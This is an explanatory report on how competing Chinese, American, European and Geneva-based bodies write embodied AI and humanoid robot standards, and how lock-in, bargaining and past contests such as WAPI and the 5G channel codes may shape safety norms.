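# How competition over embodied AI standards could shape international safety norms

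## What embodied AI standards are and who writes them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine body, such as a humanoid robot. Standards for it are published technical documents that set the terms, data formats, connectors, safety limits and test methods that makers, buyers and inspectors share. Most are voluntary, but they affect safety because lawmakers and purchasers often adopt them instead of writing their own requirements. Adopting a standard also means adopting its safety assumptions, which are the premises it relies on about the machine and the people near it. For example, a clause on emergency stops may rely on the premise that cutting the power makes a robot safe. This is true of an arm bolted to the floor but not of a dynamically stable robot, which stays upright only while its controller keeps balancing it.

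Committees in China, the United States, Europe and the international bodies based in Geneva are drafting embodied AI standards at the same time, while Chinese firms build most of the world's humanoid robots. This raises the question of whether one country's technical choices will become everyone else's defaults.

### What counts as embodied AI

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, define an embodied AI system by its capabilities. It takes in sight, sound and touch, makes its own decisions, acts on the world and learns from the result. Its body can take any shape, so drones, four-legged robots, self-driving cars and factory arms can all qualify, but a humanoid that only waves at visitors from a reception desk probably does not. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place the field at the overlap of two older ones,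 classical robots, which have little autonomy, and software agents, which have no body. They also concede that the term is used partly to market new products as different from ordinary robotics.

Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer treat embodied AI as a spectrum. They place the Walker S2, a humanoid robot that changes its own batteries, made by the Chinese firm UBTech, near the lower end. Standards writers have to state what their document covers, which is awkward when the subject is a spectrum. When the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, started work on embodied AI, it noted in its *Focus Group on Embodied Artificial Intelligence for Multimedia Technologies Terms of Reference* that there was no global consensus on terminology, architecture or methods of evaluation.

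China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has proposed a definition that covers only humanoid robots. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), its draft guideline of August 2026 describes them as AI-driven "intelligent terminals" with human-like forms and capabilities that can perform complex tasks autonomously. Read literally, this definition excludes remotely controlled humanoids, though they can injure a bystander just as badly.

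### One robot in a warehouse

Suppose a two-legged humanoid carries crates from shelves to a conveyor. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has documents, finished or in draft, for nearly every part of that job. Their stages are given as ISO listed them in June 2026.

The terms used for a robot and its setting determine which safety standard applies. ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary standard, was under revision. For its draft standard on industrial mobile robots, ISO defines an "industrial environment" as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. A warehouse closed to the public fits this definition, but if the owner moves a humanoid from there to a shop floor open to the public, the relevant standard becomes ISO 13482. ISO says the new edition of that standard covers service robots in personal, professional and commercial use.

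The robot's control software learned from recordings of movements and surroundings. A working draft standard, ISO 26264-1, covers such recordings. The entry *ISO/WD 26264-1*, from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, describes requirements for quality, security and privacy throughout a dataset's life. The requirements would apply to industrial, service and medical humanoids, whether they move on legs or wheels.

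ISO has published a standard for the plate that mounts the robot's hand to its wrist, and a new project covers the electrical connection through that joint. The robot also needs common messages to share aisles with another maker's vehicles. ISO 21423, which covers communication between industrial mobile robots, had reached its final draft. Another project covers how robots use lifts and automatic doors.

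The main text for safety limits is ISO 25785-1, which was still a committee draft in June 2026. ISO describes it as covering industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, whatever their number of legs, wheels or arms. According to the project proposal, which the British manufacturing association MTA published, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, ISO 10218 for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot that moves about, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings. None of the three therefore covers a warehouse humanoid. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the American standards organisation ASTM International argues more broadly that existing standards suit static, isolated machines and overlook both dynamic stability and untrained users.

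A limit on how hard a robot may press against a person is of little use until laboratories agree on how to measure the pressure. ISO has published test methods for forces and pressures in human–robot contact, but its new document on the limits themselves, ISO 15066-1, was only a registered project. Another final draft covers tests of how legged robots walk, which concern performance more than safety.

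Certification is the last step, in which a laboratory tests the robot against one or more of these documents and issues a certificate. As long as ISO 25785-1 remains a draft, nobody can certify the crate carrier against a finished ISO safety standard for balancing industrial robots.

### Standards, regulations and certificates

News reports use the word "standard" for several different things. A World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, defines most of the terms needed to tell them apart.

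A *voluntary standard*, such as ISO 10218, is a document that a recognised body has approved for common and repeated use but that nobody has to follow. A customer can still make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

A *technical regulation* also specifies product characteristics, but compliance is mandatory. A government may write one from scratch or base it on a voluntary standard, in which case the committee's engineering choices become legally binding.

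A *certificate* is the result of conformity assessment, the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a standard or a rule. It shows only that a particular product met the requirements of a particular document, so a product can pass and still be dangerous if the document contains a poor safety assumption. Perlo and colleagues add that high autonomy and continuous learning strain existing methods of testing. A robot that keeps learning may behave differently a few months after an inspector approves it.

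A *de facto standard* is a format or interface that most people use because others already do, without any body having approved it. One may have begun in June 2026, when the American chipmaker Nvidia presented a reference design for humanoids that uses a body from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer (Chan, 2026, *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*, Associated Press). If enough laboratories write software for that body, its joints and control commands could become the default without a vote, and safety engineers outside the two firms would have had no meeting at which to object.

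The WTO treaty links voluntary standards to regulations. Where a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, members must use it as a basis for their technical regulations, unless it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective such as human safety or national security. A regulation that serves such an objective and follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though other members can rebut that presumption.

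### Who sits in each body

ISO admits one organisation per country, known as a national body, and gives full members the right to vote. Companies and individuals cannot join. SAC represents China, ANSI the United States and DIN Germany. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology, works the same way through national committees. Each voting member has one vote, so China's vote counts the same as any other country's, however many robots its firms sell.

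Firms take part in international standards work through their national standards body. DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets* describes a German committee that mirrors ISO's work on humanoid datasets. In the United States, two employees of the engineering consultancy Exponent joined the standards committee of A3, an automation trade association, and went on from there to international work. Both were to contribute to the revision of ISO 13482. One was also involved in the early drafting of ISO 25785-1, and the other took part in the US delegation. A national vote therefore tends to reflect the views of whoever can spare staff for years of meetings, which favours large firms and consultancies over groups such as warehouse workers.

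The ITU's members are governments, but companies and universities can also take part under separate classes of membership. One of its study groups set up a focus group on embodied AI, FG-EAI, on 19 February 2026. Any individual from an ITU member country can join FG-EAI for free, which makes it far more open than an ISO committee. Its official subject is multimedia technology, but the nine working groups the ITU lists include data, models, interfaces, connectivity and benchmarking, with subgroups for factories, households, hospitals and power grids. FG-EAI does preparatory work and reports to its parent study group, but it cannot approve standards. Its term is one year from its first meeting unless the parent group extends it.

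Three organisations with American roots do not vote by country. At the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), individual experts vote on some projects and companies vote on others. ASTM International admits people and firms directly and balances producers and users on its committees. UL Standards & Engagement also drafts through committees of mixed interests, while a separate company, UL Solutions, sells testing and certification. A Chinese or German firm can take part in any of them without the backing of its national body. The United States and the European Union have long disagreed over whether these organisations' documents count as "international standards" under the WTO treaty. The United States looks at how a body works, while the European Union prefers ISO, IEC and ITU.

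China has its own national and sector standards. National standards carry the prefix GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are recommended, while ministries issue sector standards for the industries they oversee. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported in October that the State Administration for Market Regulation had approved six national standards for humanoids, including a GB/T document on how the robots perceive their surroundings. Daimon, which specialises in vision-based touch sensing, helped draft them. An MIIT committee, MIIT/TC08, is responsible for sector standards for humanoids. *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standardisation, lists the committee's six domains, which range from common foundations and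 components to safety and ethics.

### ISO/TC 299 and the military exclusion

ISO's robotics committee is ISO/TC 299, and the Swedish Institute for Standards provides its secretariat. In June 2026, ISO listed 33 participating members, which vote, and 10 observers. The committee had 34 published standards and 23 in preparation. It had fifteen working groups of its own and one on medical robots shared with the IEC. Some deal with long-standing subjects such as vocabulary and industrial safety. Others work on subjects closely related to the new machines. WG 12 drafts safety rules for dynamically stable industrial robots, WG 16 works on humanoid datasets, and WG 8 collects biomechanical data on contact between robots and people.

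The joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence, the IEEE and the International Federation of Robotics are among the bodies that can read TC 299's papers through liaison arrangements. The ITU was not on the liaison list, although its focus group has taken up terminology and data for much the same machines, so two vocabularies could easily result.

TC 299's scope is robotics "excluding toys and military applications". The exclusion depends on a machine's use rather than its design, so a humanoid model that is within scope when it carries crates in a warehouse is outside it when it carries ammunition for an army.

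Embodied AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer cite a prediction in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that embodied systems will observe, decide and act on the battlefield by themselves. Chan reports that the Pentagon has listed Unitree among companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, a claim Beijing rejects.

Armies still benefit from standards for such machines, because a common connector, message format or dataset rule makes a robot cheaper to build and adapt for every buyer. But the exclusion means that the safety requirements cover only civilian use. TC 299 writes no document on how a soldier should halt an armed humanoid or how a maker should prevent a customer from arming a warehouse model. Its delegates also have no mandate to negotiate over military use, so a government worried about it has to use other instruments,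 such as arms-control talks or import bans.

### The market in 2026

Chan put China's share of the humanoid market at roughly 85% in July 2026. Counts for the first half of the year are mostly higher. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide, 95% of them from Chinese makers (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 and put the Chinese share at 97% (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000, with 86% coming from the five largest makers, all Chinese (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*). The exact percentages deserve little weight because the totals differ by almost a third, but Chinese makers clearly dominate in all three counts.

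Two sources interpret the same IDC figure differently. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presents 77.9% as the share that China shipped, while Koetsier presents about 78% as the share that Chinese customers bought. Koetsier's reading fits the other counts better. It also implies that only about a fifth of the humanoids went to buyers outside China, so most have not yet had to comply with foreign safety rules.

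MIIT counted more than 140 Chinese makers of humanoid robots and over 330 models in January 2026, according to Gasgoo's *MIIT Clarifies Next Key Priorities for Humanoid Robots*. By July the ministry's count of models had passed 400, more than half of the world total. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) still put the number of makers at over 140 in late August. Sales are concentrated in two firms, Agibot and Unitree, which accounted for more than half of IDC's total. Each shipped over 5,000 humanoids in 2025, by the research firm Omdia's estimate, while American rivals such as Tesla and Figure AI shipped a few hundred each at most.

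Few of these robots do work like carrying crates. IDC found that about 69% went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. The committees setting limits for humanoids in ordinary workplaces therefore have little data on accidents there.

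## Why technical choices become hard to reverse, and what earlier contests show

Few humanoids do productive work yet, so changing their connectors or data formats is still fairly cheap. The cost rises as more people build on them. This process ends in lock-in, when switching to a better option would cost most users more than they would gain. A locked-in choice may have been poor from the start. Lock-in could therefore keep a mistaken assumption about falling robots or untrained bystanders in a safety standard long after engineers have recognized the mistake.

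### How lock-in builds up

The process that makes a technical choice hard to reverse usually starts with network effects, in which each user of a product gains when other people use it too. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. Wrist connectors for robot hands work similarly, because a popular connector attracts more makers of hands.

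*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies, A and B, competing for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them also gain from each earlier buyer who made the same choice. Suppose *g* is the advantage that buyers who prefer B see in it, and *r* is the value that each earlier buyer adds. These buyers choose A instead once *r* times A's lead exceeds *g*. If *g* is 10 and *r* is 1, this happens when A is 11 sales ahead, and everyone buys A from then on. B can win in the same way. Until one side crosses its threshold, the lead moves up or down at random with each buyer, so one technology will eventually win, but nobody can tell in advance which. Arthur wrote in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that small events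 "are not always averaged away".

The winning technology may not be the better one. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first buyer and technology B is worth 4. A's value rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, and B's would rise by 3. Each buyer sensibly picks A, so B's value stays at 4. After a hundred sales, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 if everyone had chosen it instead. Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo the result, and that buyers who try to guess the winner can make lock-in worse.

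Other economists doubt that this happens often. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, rests on weak evidence, and that the owner of a much better technology has an incentive to pay early users to switch. Their objection is weaker for safety, because the people who would gain from a better emergency stop are scattered and no firm can easily charge them for it.

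Past investment also discourages users from switching, even those who do not care what anyone else uses. A laboratory that has recorded thousands of hours of movement with one robot hand would have to convert or repeat the recordings for another. Test houses have also bought rigs, and manufacturers have paid for certificates. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey these switching costs together with network effects, because the two often occur in the same market. In 1985, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner had shown how a whole industry can get stuck with an old technology. Every firm may prefer the new one, but if each is unsure whether the others will follow, all may wait.

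Patents give the firms that own them a reason to push for a technical choice early and defend it later. A patent is "standard-essential" if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. ISO, IEC and ITU ask owners of such patents to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This limits the price, but the owner still collects royalties from its rivals.

Early drafting matters partly because, by the time a draft reaches a ballot, somebody has chosen its structure, vocabulary and test methods, and a delegate who objects must offer replacement text that fits. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) examines whether technical reasoning or power decides who wins in international standard-setting, and attributes much of the outcome to domestic organisation. Mattli and Büthe later surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted about 200 interviews. Their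 summary, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), reports that influence in ISO and IEC went to countries whose firms learned of new work early and spoke with a single voice. European national bodies were good at both, while the many competing American organisations often were not. By this account, China is well placed in robotics, since SAC casts its vote and a ministry committee coordinates the industry's drafting at home.

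Lock-in can be overcome. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) distinguishes four ways that products come to work together: everyone chooses separately, a committee negotiates, others follow a leader, or someone builds a converter. An adapter plate can join one firm's hand to another's wrist, and software can translate between data formats. Safety assumptions are harder to convert, because no adapter will make a two-legged robot safe when its power goes off.

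### A game between two blocs

Suppose two blocs have rival standards for the same part of a robot, and each must either keep its own or adopt the other's. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units, with bloc A's first. The three columns differ only in what the blocs get if both keep their own standards.

| Outcome | Weak fallback for both | Strong fallback for bloc A | Strong fallback for both |
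|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt A | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Both adopt B | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Each keeps its own | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Each takes the other's | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Stable result | A or B | A | Split |

When fallbacks are weak, both blocs do better with either common standard than with a split, but each prefers that the common standard be its own. Once both have adopted standard A, neither gains by switching alone, because bloc A would drop from 5 to 0 and bloc B from 2 to 1. The same reasoning holds for standard B, so there are two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one occurs.

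Each bloc may therefore hold out and hope that the other gives in. This version of the game has another equilibrium, in which each bloc holds out with a probability of five in six. They then end up split about 69% of the time (25 cases in 36) and receive an average payoff of 1.67 each, less than the 2 that either could have got by yielding at the start. Moving first avoids the problem. If bloc A has already published its standard and built factories around it, bloc B gets 2 by adopting that standard and 1 by holding out, so it adopts the standard.

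If bloc A's fallback rises to 3, perhaps because its home market is large enough to support a separate standard, bloc A does better with its own standard whatever bloc B does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if bloc B adopts that standard, and 3 instead of 2 if bloc B keeps its own. Bloc B can see this, so it adopts bloc A's standard and accepts 2. Bloc A gets 5 without having to use its fallback. Any fallback above 2 would lead to the same result.

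If both fallbacks rise to 3, both blocs keep their own standards. A rule such as the US ban on foreign-made humanoids makes this case more likely, because it reduces what the blocs can earn across the border from a shared standard. A common standard would still yield 7 units in total, compared with 6 under separate standards, so bloc A could offer bloc B between 1 and 2 units to join. The offer might be cheap patent licences, a committee chair, or the use of some of bloc B's technology in the common standard.

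Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* found that the parties to conflicts over broadcasting, radio spectrum and telecommunications were on the "Pareto frontier", where one side can gain only if another loses. They disagreed over which point on it to choose. Krasner argues that powerful states can influence the result by deciding who takes part, by moving first, or by changing the payoffs through threats and offers on other matters.

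The model leaves out disagreements among firms within a bloc, committees' ability to divide a standard into parts, and the small countries that have to live with a choice others made. For safety, its most serious omission is harm to bystanders. Suppose that standard A assumes that cutting the power makes a robot safe, and that the resulting falls do 4 units of harm to bystanders, compared with 1 unit under B. Counting bystanders as well as the blocs, a common A is worth 3 units and a common B is worth 6. If bloc A has the strong fallback, the blocs still settle on A, because bystanders have no say in the choice.

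### WAPI at ISO

China's attempt to set a wireless security standard is the clearest case of a bloc with a weak fallback. In 2003 it issued WAPI, a method for securing Wi-Fi connections, as a national standard, and then announced that wireless devices sold in China would have to support it. To comply, foreign makers needed an encryption method that China had disclosed to only eleven Chinese companies. The United States objected, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

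China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC as an amendment to their wireless standard. It competed with 802.11i, the security amendment from IEEE, whose Wi-Fi standards most of the world's equipment already followed. The draft published as ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005) gives the voting period as 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006. InformationWeek reported that 22% supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i. The Chinese standards group behind WAPI counted 8 votes for its proposal and 24 for 802.11i, according to CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006). The two sets of figures are consistent only if the percentages were calculated from different vote totals, about 36 votes on WAPI and 28 on 802.11i.

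Some national bodies objected that China had developed WAPI largely in private, that parts of the technology remained secret, and that it appeared to be incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. The secrecy was a security problem because outside experts could not look for flaws in an algorithm they had not seen. China declassified the cipher in January 2006, when voting was nearly over. The Chinese group replied that 802.11i had hundreds of loopholes and accused its backers of spreading false information. Members also complained of intense lobbying during the ballot.

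ISO and IEC published 802.11i in July 2006, and ISO/IEC records list the WAPI amendment as deleted in April 2007. In 2008 the China National Body stated that 802.11i would not become a Chinese national standard. It resubmitted WAPI in 2009 and, according to the Linux Wireless wiki, this time won a majority in a January 2010 ballot despite American and British opposition. But the parties could not resolve the comments, and China withdrew the proposal in late 2011.

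From 2009, Chinese regulators approved Wi-Fi phones only if they also supported WAPI, so foreign makers added it for the Chinese market. The mandate made WAPI available on phones, but people, even in China, used the ordinary Wi-Fi security that the phones still had.

The dispute over WAPI continued even after the technology had little chance of wide adoption. IEEE's *8802-2020 FDIS Ballot comments and responses* (2022) shows China's national body still voting against the current edition of the Wi-Fi standard. The convenor of the ISO/IEC working group had an address at IWNCOMM, the company behind WAPI. ISO and IEC published the standard that year despite China's vote.

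### The 5G channel codes

The contest over 5G channel codes had no entrenched winner, and it ended with the standard split between rival codes. A channel code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by a poor signal. In 2016 the firms in 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile-phone standards, had three main candidates. Turbo codes were already used in 4G, LDPC codes were decades old and common in other equipment, and polar codes were new. Huawei was the chief promoter of polar codes, although the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had invented them.

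At first, the camps crossed national lines. At a meeting in Gothenburg in August 2016, the Chinese firms ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo joined Qualcomm, Samsung and Nokia in backing LDPC for data, while Huawei's supporters included Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia. By the October meeting in Lisbon, most Chinese firms had moved to a proposal that used LDPC for large blocks of data and polar codes for small ones, though Lenovo stayed with LDPC. A rival group that included Ericsson, LG, NEC, Orange and Sony wanted LDPC with turbo codes. In AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), the group warned of "significant risk" in implementing polar codes, which had no commercial implementations yet.

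At the Lisbon meeting, the firms chose LDPC for large blocks of data and postponed the other decisions. In November, in Reno, Nevada, they agreed to use LDPC for all user data on fast mobile broadband and polar codes for control information, the short messages that a phone and a base station use to arrange their connection. *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (2018), a tutorial on the result, remarks that the details of a standard are often a *quid pro quo* among companies.

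When Chinese internet users later accused Lenovo of betraying Huawei, Lenovo's vice president Huang Ying answered that the debates had concerned technology and company interests. China Policy's *global 5G standards* summarises that account, including Huang's statement that a proposal needed more than 71% of votes. Lenovo had supported polar codes in Reno, and Huawei thanked it publicly. Chinese firms disagreed in 2016, but the anger at Lenovo gave them a reason to be more careful about disagreeing again.

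Patents partly explain why the choice mattered so much to its promoters. According to ABI Research's *5G NR coding schemes*, the basic LDPC patents had expired and no company dominated the remaining ones, while patents on the much newer polar codes were in force. Using polar codes in the control channel therefore meant licensing income and bargaining power for the firms that held those patents.

Every 5G phone now contains both LDPC and polar codes, and 3GPP took them as the baseline for 6G. At a meeting in Bengaluru in August 2025, the moderator asked firms which code they wanted for downlink control messages. All 23 replies recorded in 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025) named polar codes, including the replies from Ericsson, LG and NEC, which had signed the 2016 warning. Several gave reuse or maturity as their reason. Polar codes had worked well in the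 meantime, which partly explains the preference. But Ericsson also wanted any extension to help 5G and 6G share hardware, and advised against changes that would gain only a few tenths of a decibel.

The codes for the shortest control messages are a clearer example of the same habit because they have a known defect. ZTE reported that, beyond some point, the codes' error rate stops falling even as the signal improves. Ericsson called the codes "tried and true" and did not want further study that might affect hardware without good reason. By February 2026, the moderator of a later meeting had listed the defect among the drawbacks for members to confirm (3GPP, *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding*, 2026). The firms could still repair it in 6G, although according to Ericsson's *6G standardization*, they have agreed to reuse the 5G codes largely as they are.

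### Facial recognition and New IP at the ITU

The ITU has been more receptive to Chinese proposals, partly because fewer Western firms send engineers to it. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. One draft reportedly provided for storing people's features, including race and skin colour, in a database. Chinese companies had reportedly made all the submissions on surveillance technology over the previous three years, and the ITU had approved about half.

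It is easier to establish that a standard was approved than that it is used. Some governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own. Elsewhere, the important documents came from bodies other than the ITU. Passports store the holder's face in a format from ISO and IEC, and vendors from many countries, including China, have sent their algorithms to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for accuracy tests. The surveillance proposals also give a real example of the player missing from the two-bloc game, because vendors and governments took part in the drafting but the people whom the cameras would film did not.

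Huawei's "New IP" proposal was far more ambitious but achieved much less. In September 2019 Huawei, Chinese state-owned operators and MIIT asked an ITU advisory group to start work on a new architecture for the internet. They argued that existing protocols could not guarantee delivery times well enough for uses such as remote surgery or controlling machines remotely. Critics feared the design would make it easier for governments to identify users and cut them off, which Huawei denied.

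The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's core protocols, replied in March 2020 that it saw no need to replace them and that they could evolve to meet the new demands. The United States and European governments also opposed the plan. The ITU's members never agreed to start the programme, and their standardisation assembly of March 2022 ended without adopting it. The internet still runs on the old protocols. Parts of the idea have come back under other names, which is a reason to track proposals by their content rather than their titles.

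### What researchers can measure

Chinese nationals have headed all three Geneva standards bodies: Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, Zhao Houlin was secretary-general of the ITU from 2015 to 2022, and Shu Yinbiao was president of the IEC from 2020 to 2022. These posts bring visibility and some control over agendas, but their holders do not write standards, and the New IP proposal failed at the ITU during Zhao's term.

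Committee secretariats are closer to the drafting, because they schedule meetings and circulate texts. The US-China Business Council found that China's share of this work at ISO and IEC grew quickly in the 2010s, with its ISO secretariats up by more than 70%. But China started from a low base, and Germany and the United States still held more. Secretariats are also supposed to be neutral, and the number a country holds does not measure how often they have biased a text.

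Counts of proposals measure effort. According to the patent-data firm IPlytics, Huawei submitted the most technical contributions to 5G, followed by Ericsson. But a contribution may be a new code or a corrected table, and some Chinese local governments have paid firms for taking part in international standards work, which rewards volume. Adopted text would be a better measure, but it is harder to use because a committee may merge six proposals into one paragraph, and that paragraph may have no effect. Counting adopted texts would also give an approved ITU document that nobody implements the same weight as half of the 5G coding scheme.

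Büthe and Mattli avoided some of these problems by surveying firms about how they had influenced results, but the surveys predate most of China's expansion. The Regulatory Review article described a contest mainly between American and European interests, in which states played little part. That description no longer fits a field where a ministry convenes the drafting committee.

### Is China capturing the standards bodies?

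People who think so point to the trend in posts and proposals, the state's role in coordinating firms, and the pressure on Lenovo. They can also cite the ITU's approval of surveillance standards written mostly by Chinese vendors. Western absence is also part of their case. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* pairs "China's rise" at ISO and IEC with "Western malaise".

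Those who think the alarm is overstated can point out that ISO rejected WAPI by a wide margin, New IP never became a work programme, and Huawei got one part of the 5G coding scheme after other firms had examined the technology and bargained over it. They can add that the complaint is old. AICGS (2011), a Washington institute for the study of Germany, reported that American standards interests accused Europeans of voting as a bloc in ISO and IEC and imposing their preferences on the rest of the world. Europe did have considerable influence in both bodies, but American technology remained dominant in many markets through other routes.

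These four contests favour the sceptics' view of the past, since Chinese proposers have not been able to push a standard through against a technology that most of the world already used. That is less reassuring about humanoids, because most of the machines are Chinese, whereas the installed equipment worked against WAPI and New IP. Polar codes are the closer parallel. The field was open, and a determined sponsor with patents and allies won them a lasting place. A country without a dominant market share can also gain such a place by drafting early, as Japan did with the care-robot work behind ISO 13482.

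China's lead in humanoid shipments may be a weaker advantage than it appears. Lock-in comes from what people have built around a machine, and they have built little around humanoids that perform at exhibitions. Lock-in will probably come sooner in research than in warehouses. Laboratories are already writing software and recording data for Chinese humanoids, while any new robot in a warehouse must fit the operator's existing vehicles, conveyors and safety procedures. Rival software may also weaken lock-in if it runs on many makers' robots. Safety limits depend least on which robots are already in use, because a government can require a test that no existing robot passes.

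## National programmes for robot standards in China, the United States, Japan and South Korea

China has given much of the drafting of robot safety requirements to a ministry committee that includes its leading robot makers, while the United States leaves drafting to private organisations. Japan and South Korea fall in between. Their ministries pay for development and steer the standards, but industry experts do much of the writing.

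### China's programme since 2025

China began writing national standards for humanoids before it had a committee dedicated to them. It approved the first series for development in April 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025), and the existing national committee on robots led the drafting. In November 2025, TechNode reported that MIIT, the industry ministry, had proposed a 65-member committee for humanoids. MIIT founded the committee, MIIT/TC08, on 26 December with 76 members. This gave China a second way to set humanoid standards, because MIIT can issue the committee's sector standards without waiting for the national standards administration.

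At its first annual meeting, on 28 February 2026, the committee released a "standard system". This is a plan of the documents that China intends to write and contains no technical requirements itself. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users contributed, according to SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. The system has six parts:

- common foundations, such as general technical norms
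- "brain-inspired intelligence and intelligent computing", which covers AI models and their data
- limbs and components
- complete machines and their software
- applications
- safety and ethics, which apply from design to disposal

The committee also named 52 standards it considered urgent. In July it began planning a data working group because none of its six existing groups covered data from collection to use.

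An industry standard for testing embodied AI took effect in China on 1 June 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, drafted it with more than 40 other institutions. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as the country's first industry standard for embodied AI. In July, MIIT proposed standards for humanoids in home appliance factories and in electrical substations, where wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of inspection points, according to *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026).

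The August 2026 draft guideline called for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and for more than 200 firms to take part in putting them into use. The Chinese wording of the second goal, reported for Xinhua by 周 (2026) in *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*, refers to firms that publicise standards and promote their implementation, which a firm could do without having any robot tested. An editorial in the business newspaper Yicai, 第一财经's *完善标准体系，引领人形机器人产业行稳致远* (2026), reports that the draft also proposed that China track important international standards, encourage its firms to help write them, and seek mutual recognition with other countries.

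Comments on the draft closed on 23 September, and no final version had appeared by early December. The delay is not unusual, as MIIT's comparable guideline for AI standards was published about five months after its January 2024 draft. The ministry has issued standards and proposed new ones without waiting for the final text.

In October 2026 regulators announced the first six national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They came from the older robot committee, not MIIT/TC08 (Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026)). Five set technical requirements, with one general part and one each for perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and manipulation. The sixth covers simulation platforms for testing. All six are recommended rather than mandatory. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion control part,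 told the *Beijing Daily* that the figures were minimum requirements (北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026)). According to the official notes to the planning standard, its drafters adopted no international standard because they knew of no foreign equivalent. China's delegates will therefore already have a finished text if ISO later takes up the same subject.

On 16 November China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued five sector standards for humanoid robots under MIIT/TC08, according to *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (中金在线, 2026), a notice on a Chinese financial site. They cover training sites, training data, electric joints, dexterous hands and the grading of robots' intelligence. They took effect on publication, months before the national standards that regulators had announced a month earlier.

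On 2 December, MIIT announced that it would seek comments on nine proposed mandatory national standards, the step that bears most directly on safety. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that one would govern ethical design and others would cover electrical and mechanical safety. The ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to ask before intimate physical contact, and would forbid designs that lead users into emotional dependence. These are proposals to begin drafting, and the public had only seven days, from 3 to 9 December, to comment on them. But a finished mandatory standard would bind every maker that sells in China, including foreign ones.

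MIIT/TC08 had already been preparing for this. Yin Chengxin, who heads planning in its secretariat, told 杨 (2026), a reporter for *China Electronics News*, that the committee had begun preliminary work on several mandatory standards. It also planned an accident database and a safety-based market access system. The database may be the most valuable of these, since committees everywhere lack accident data for humanoids at work, but its value abroad will depend on whether China publishes the records.

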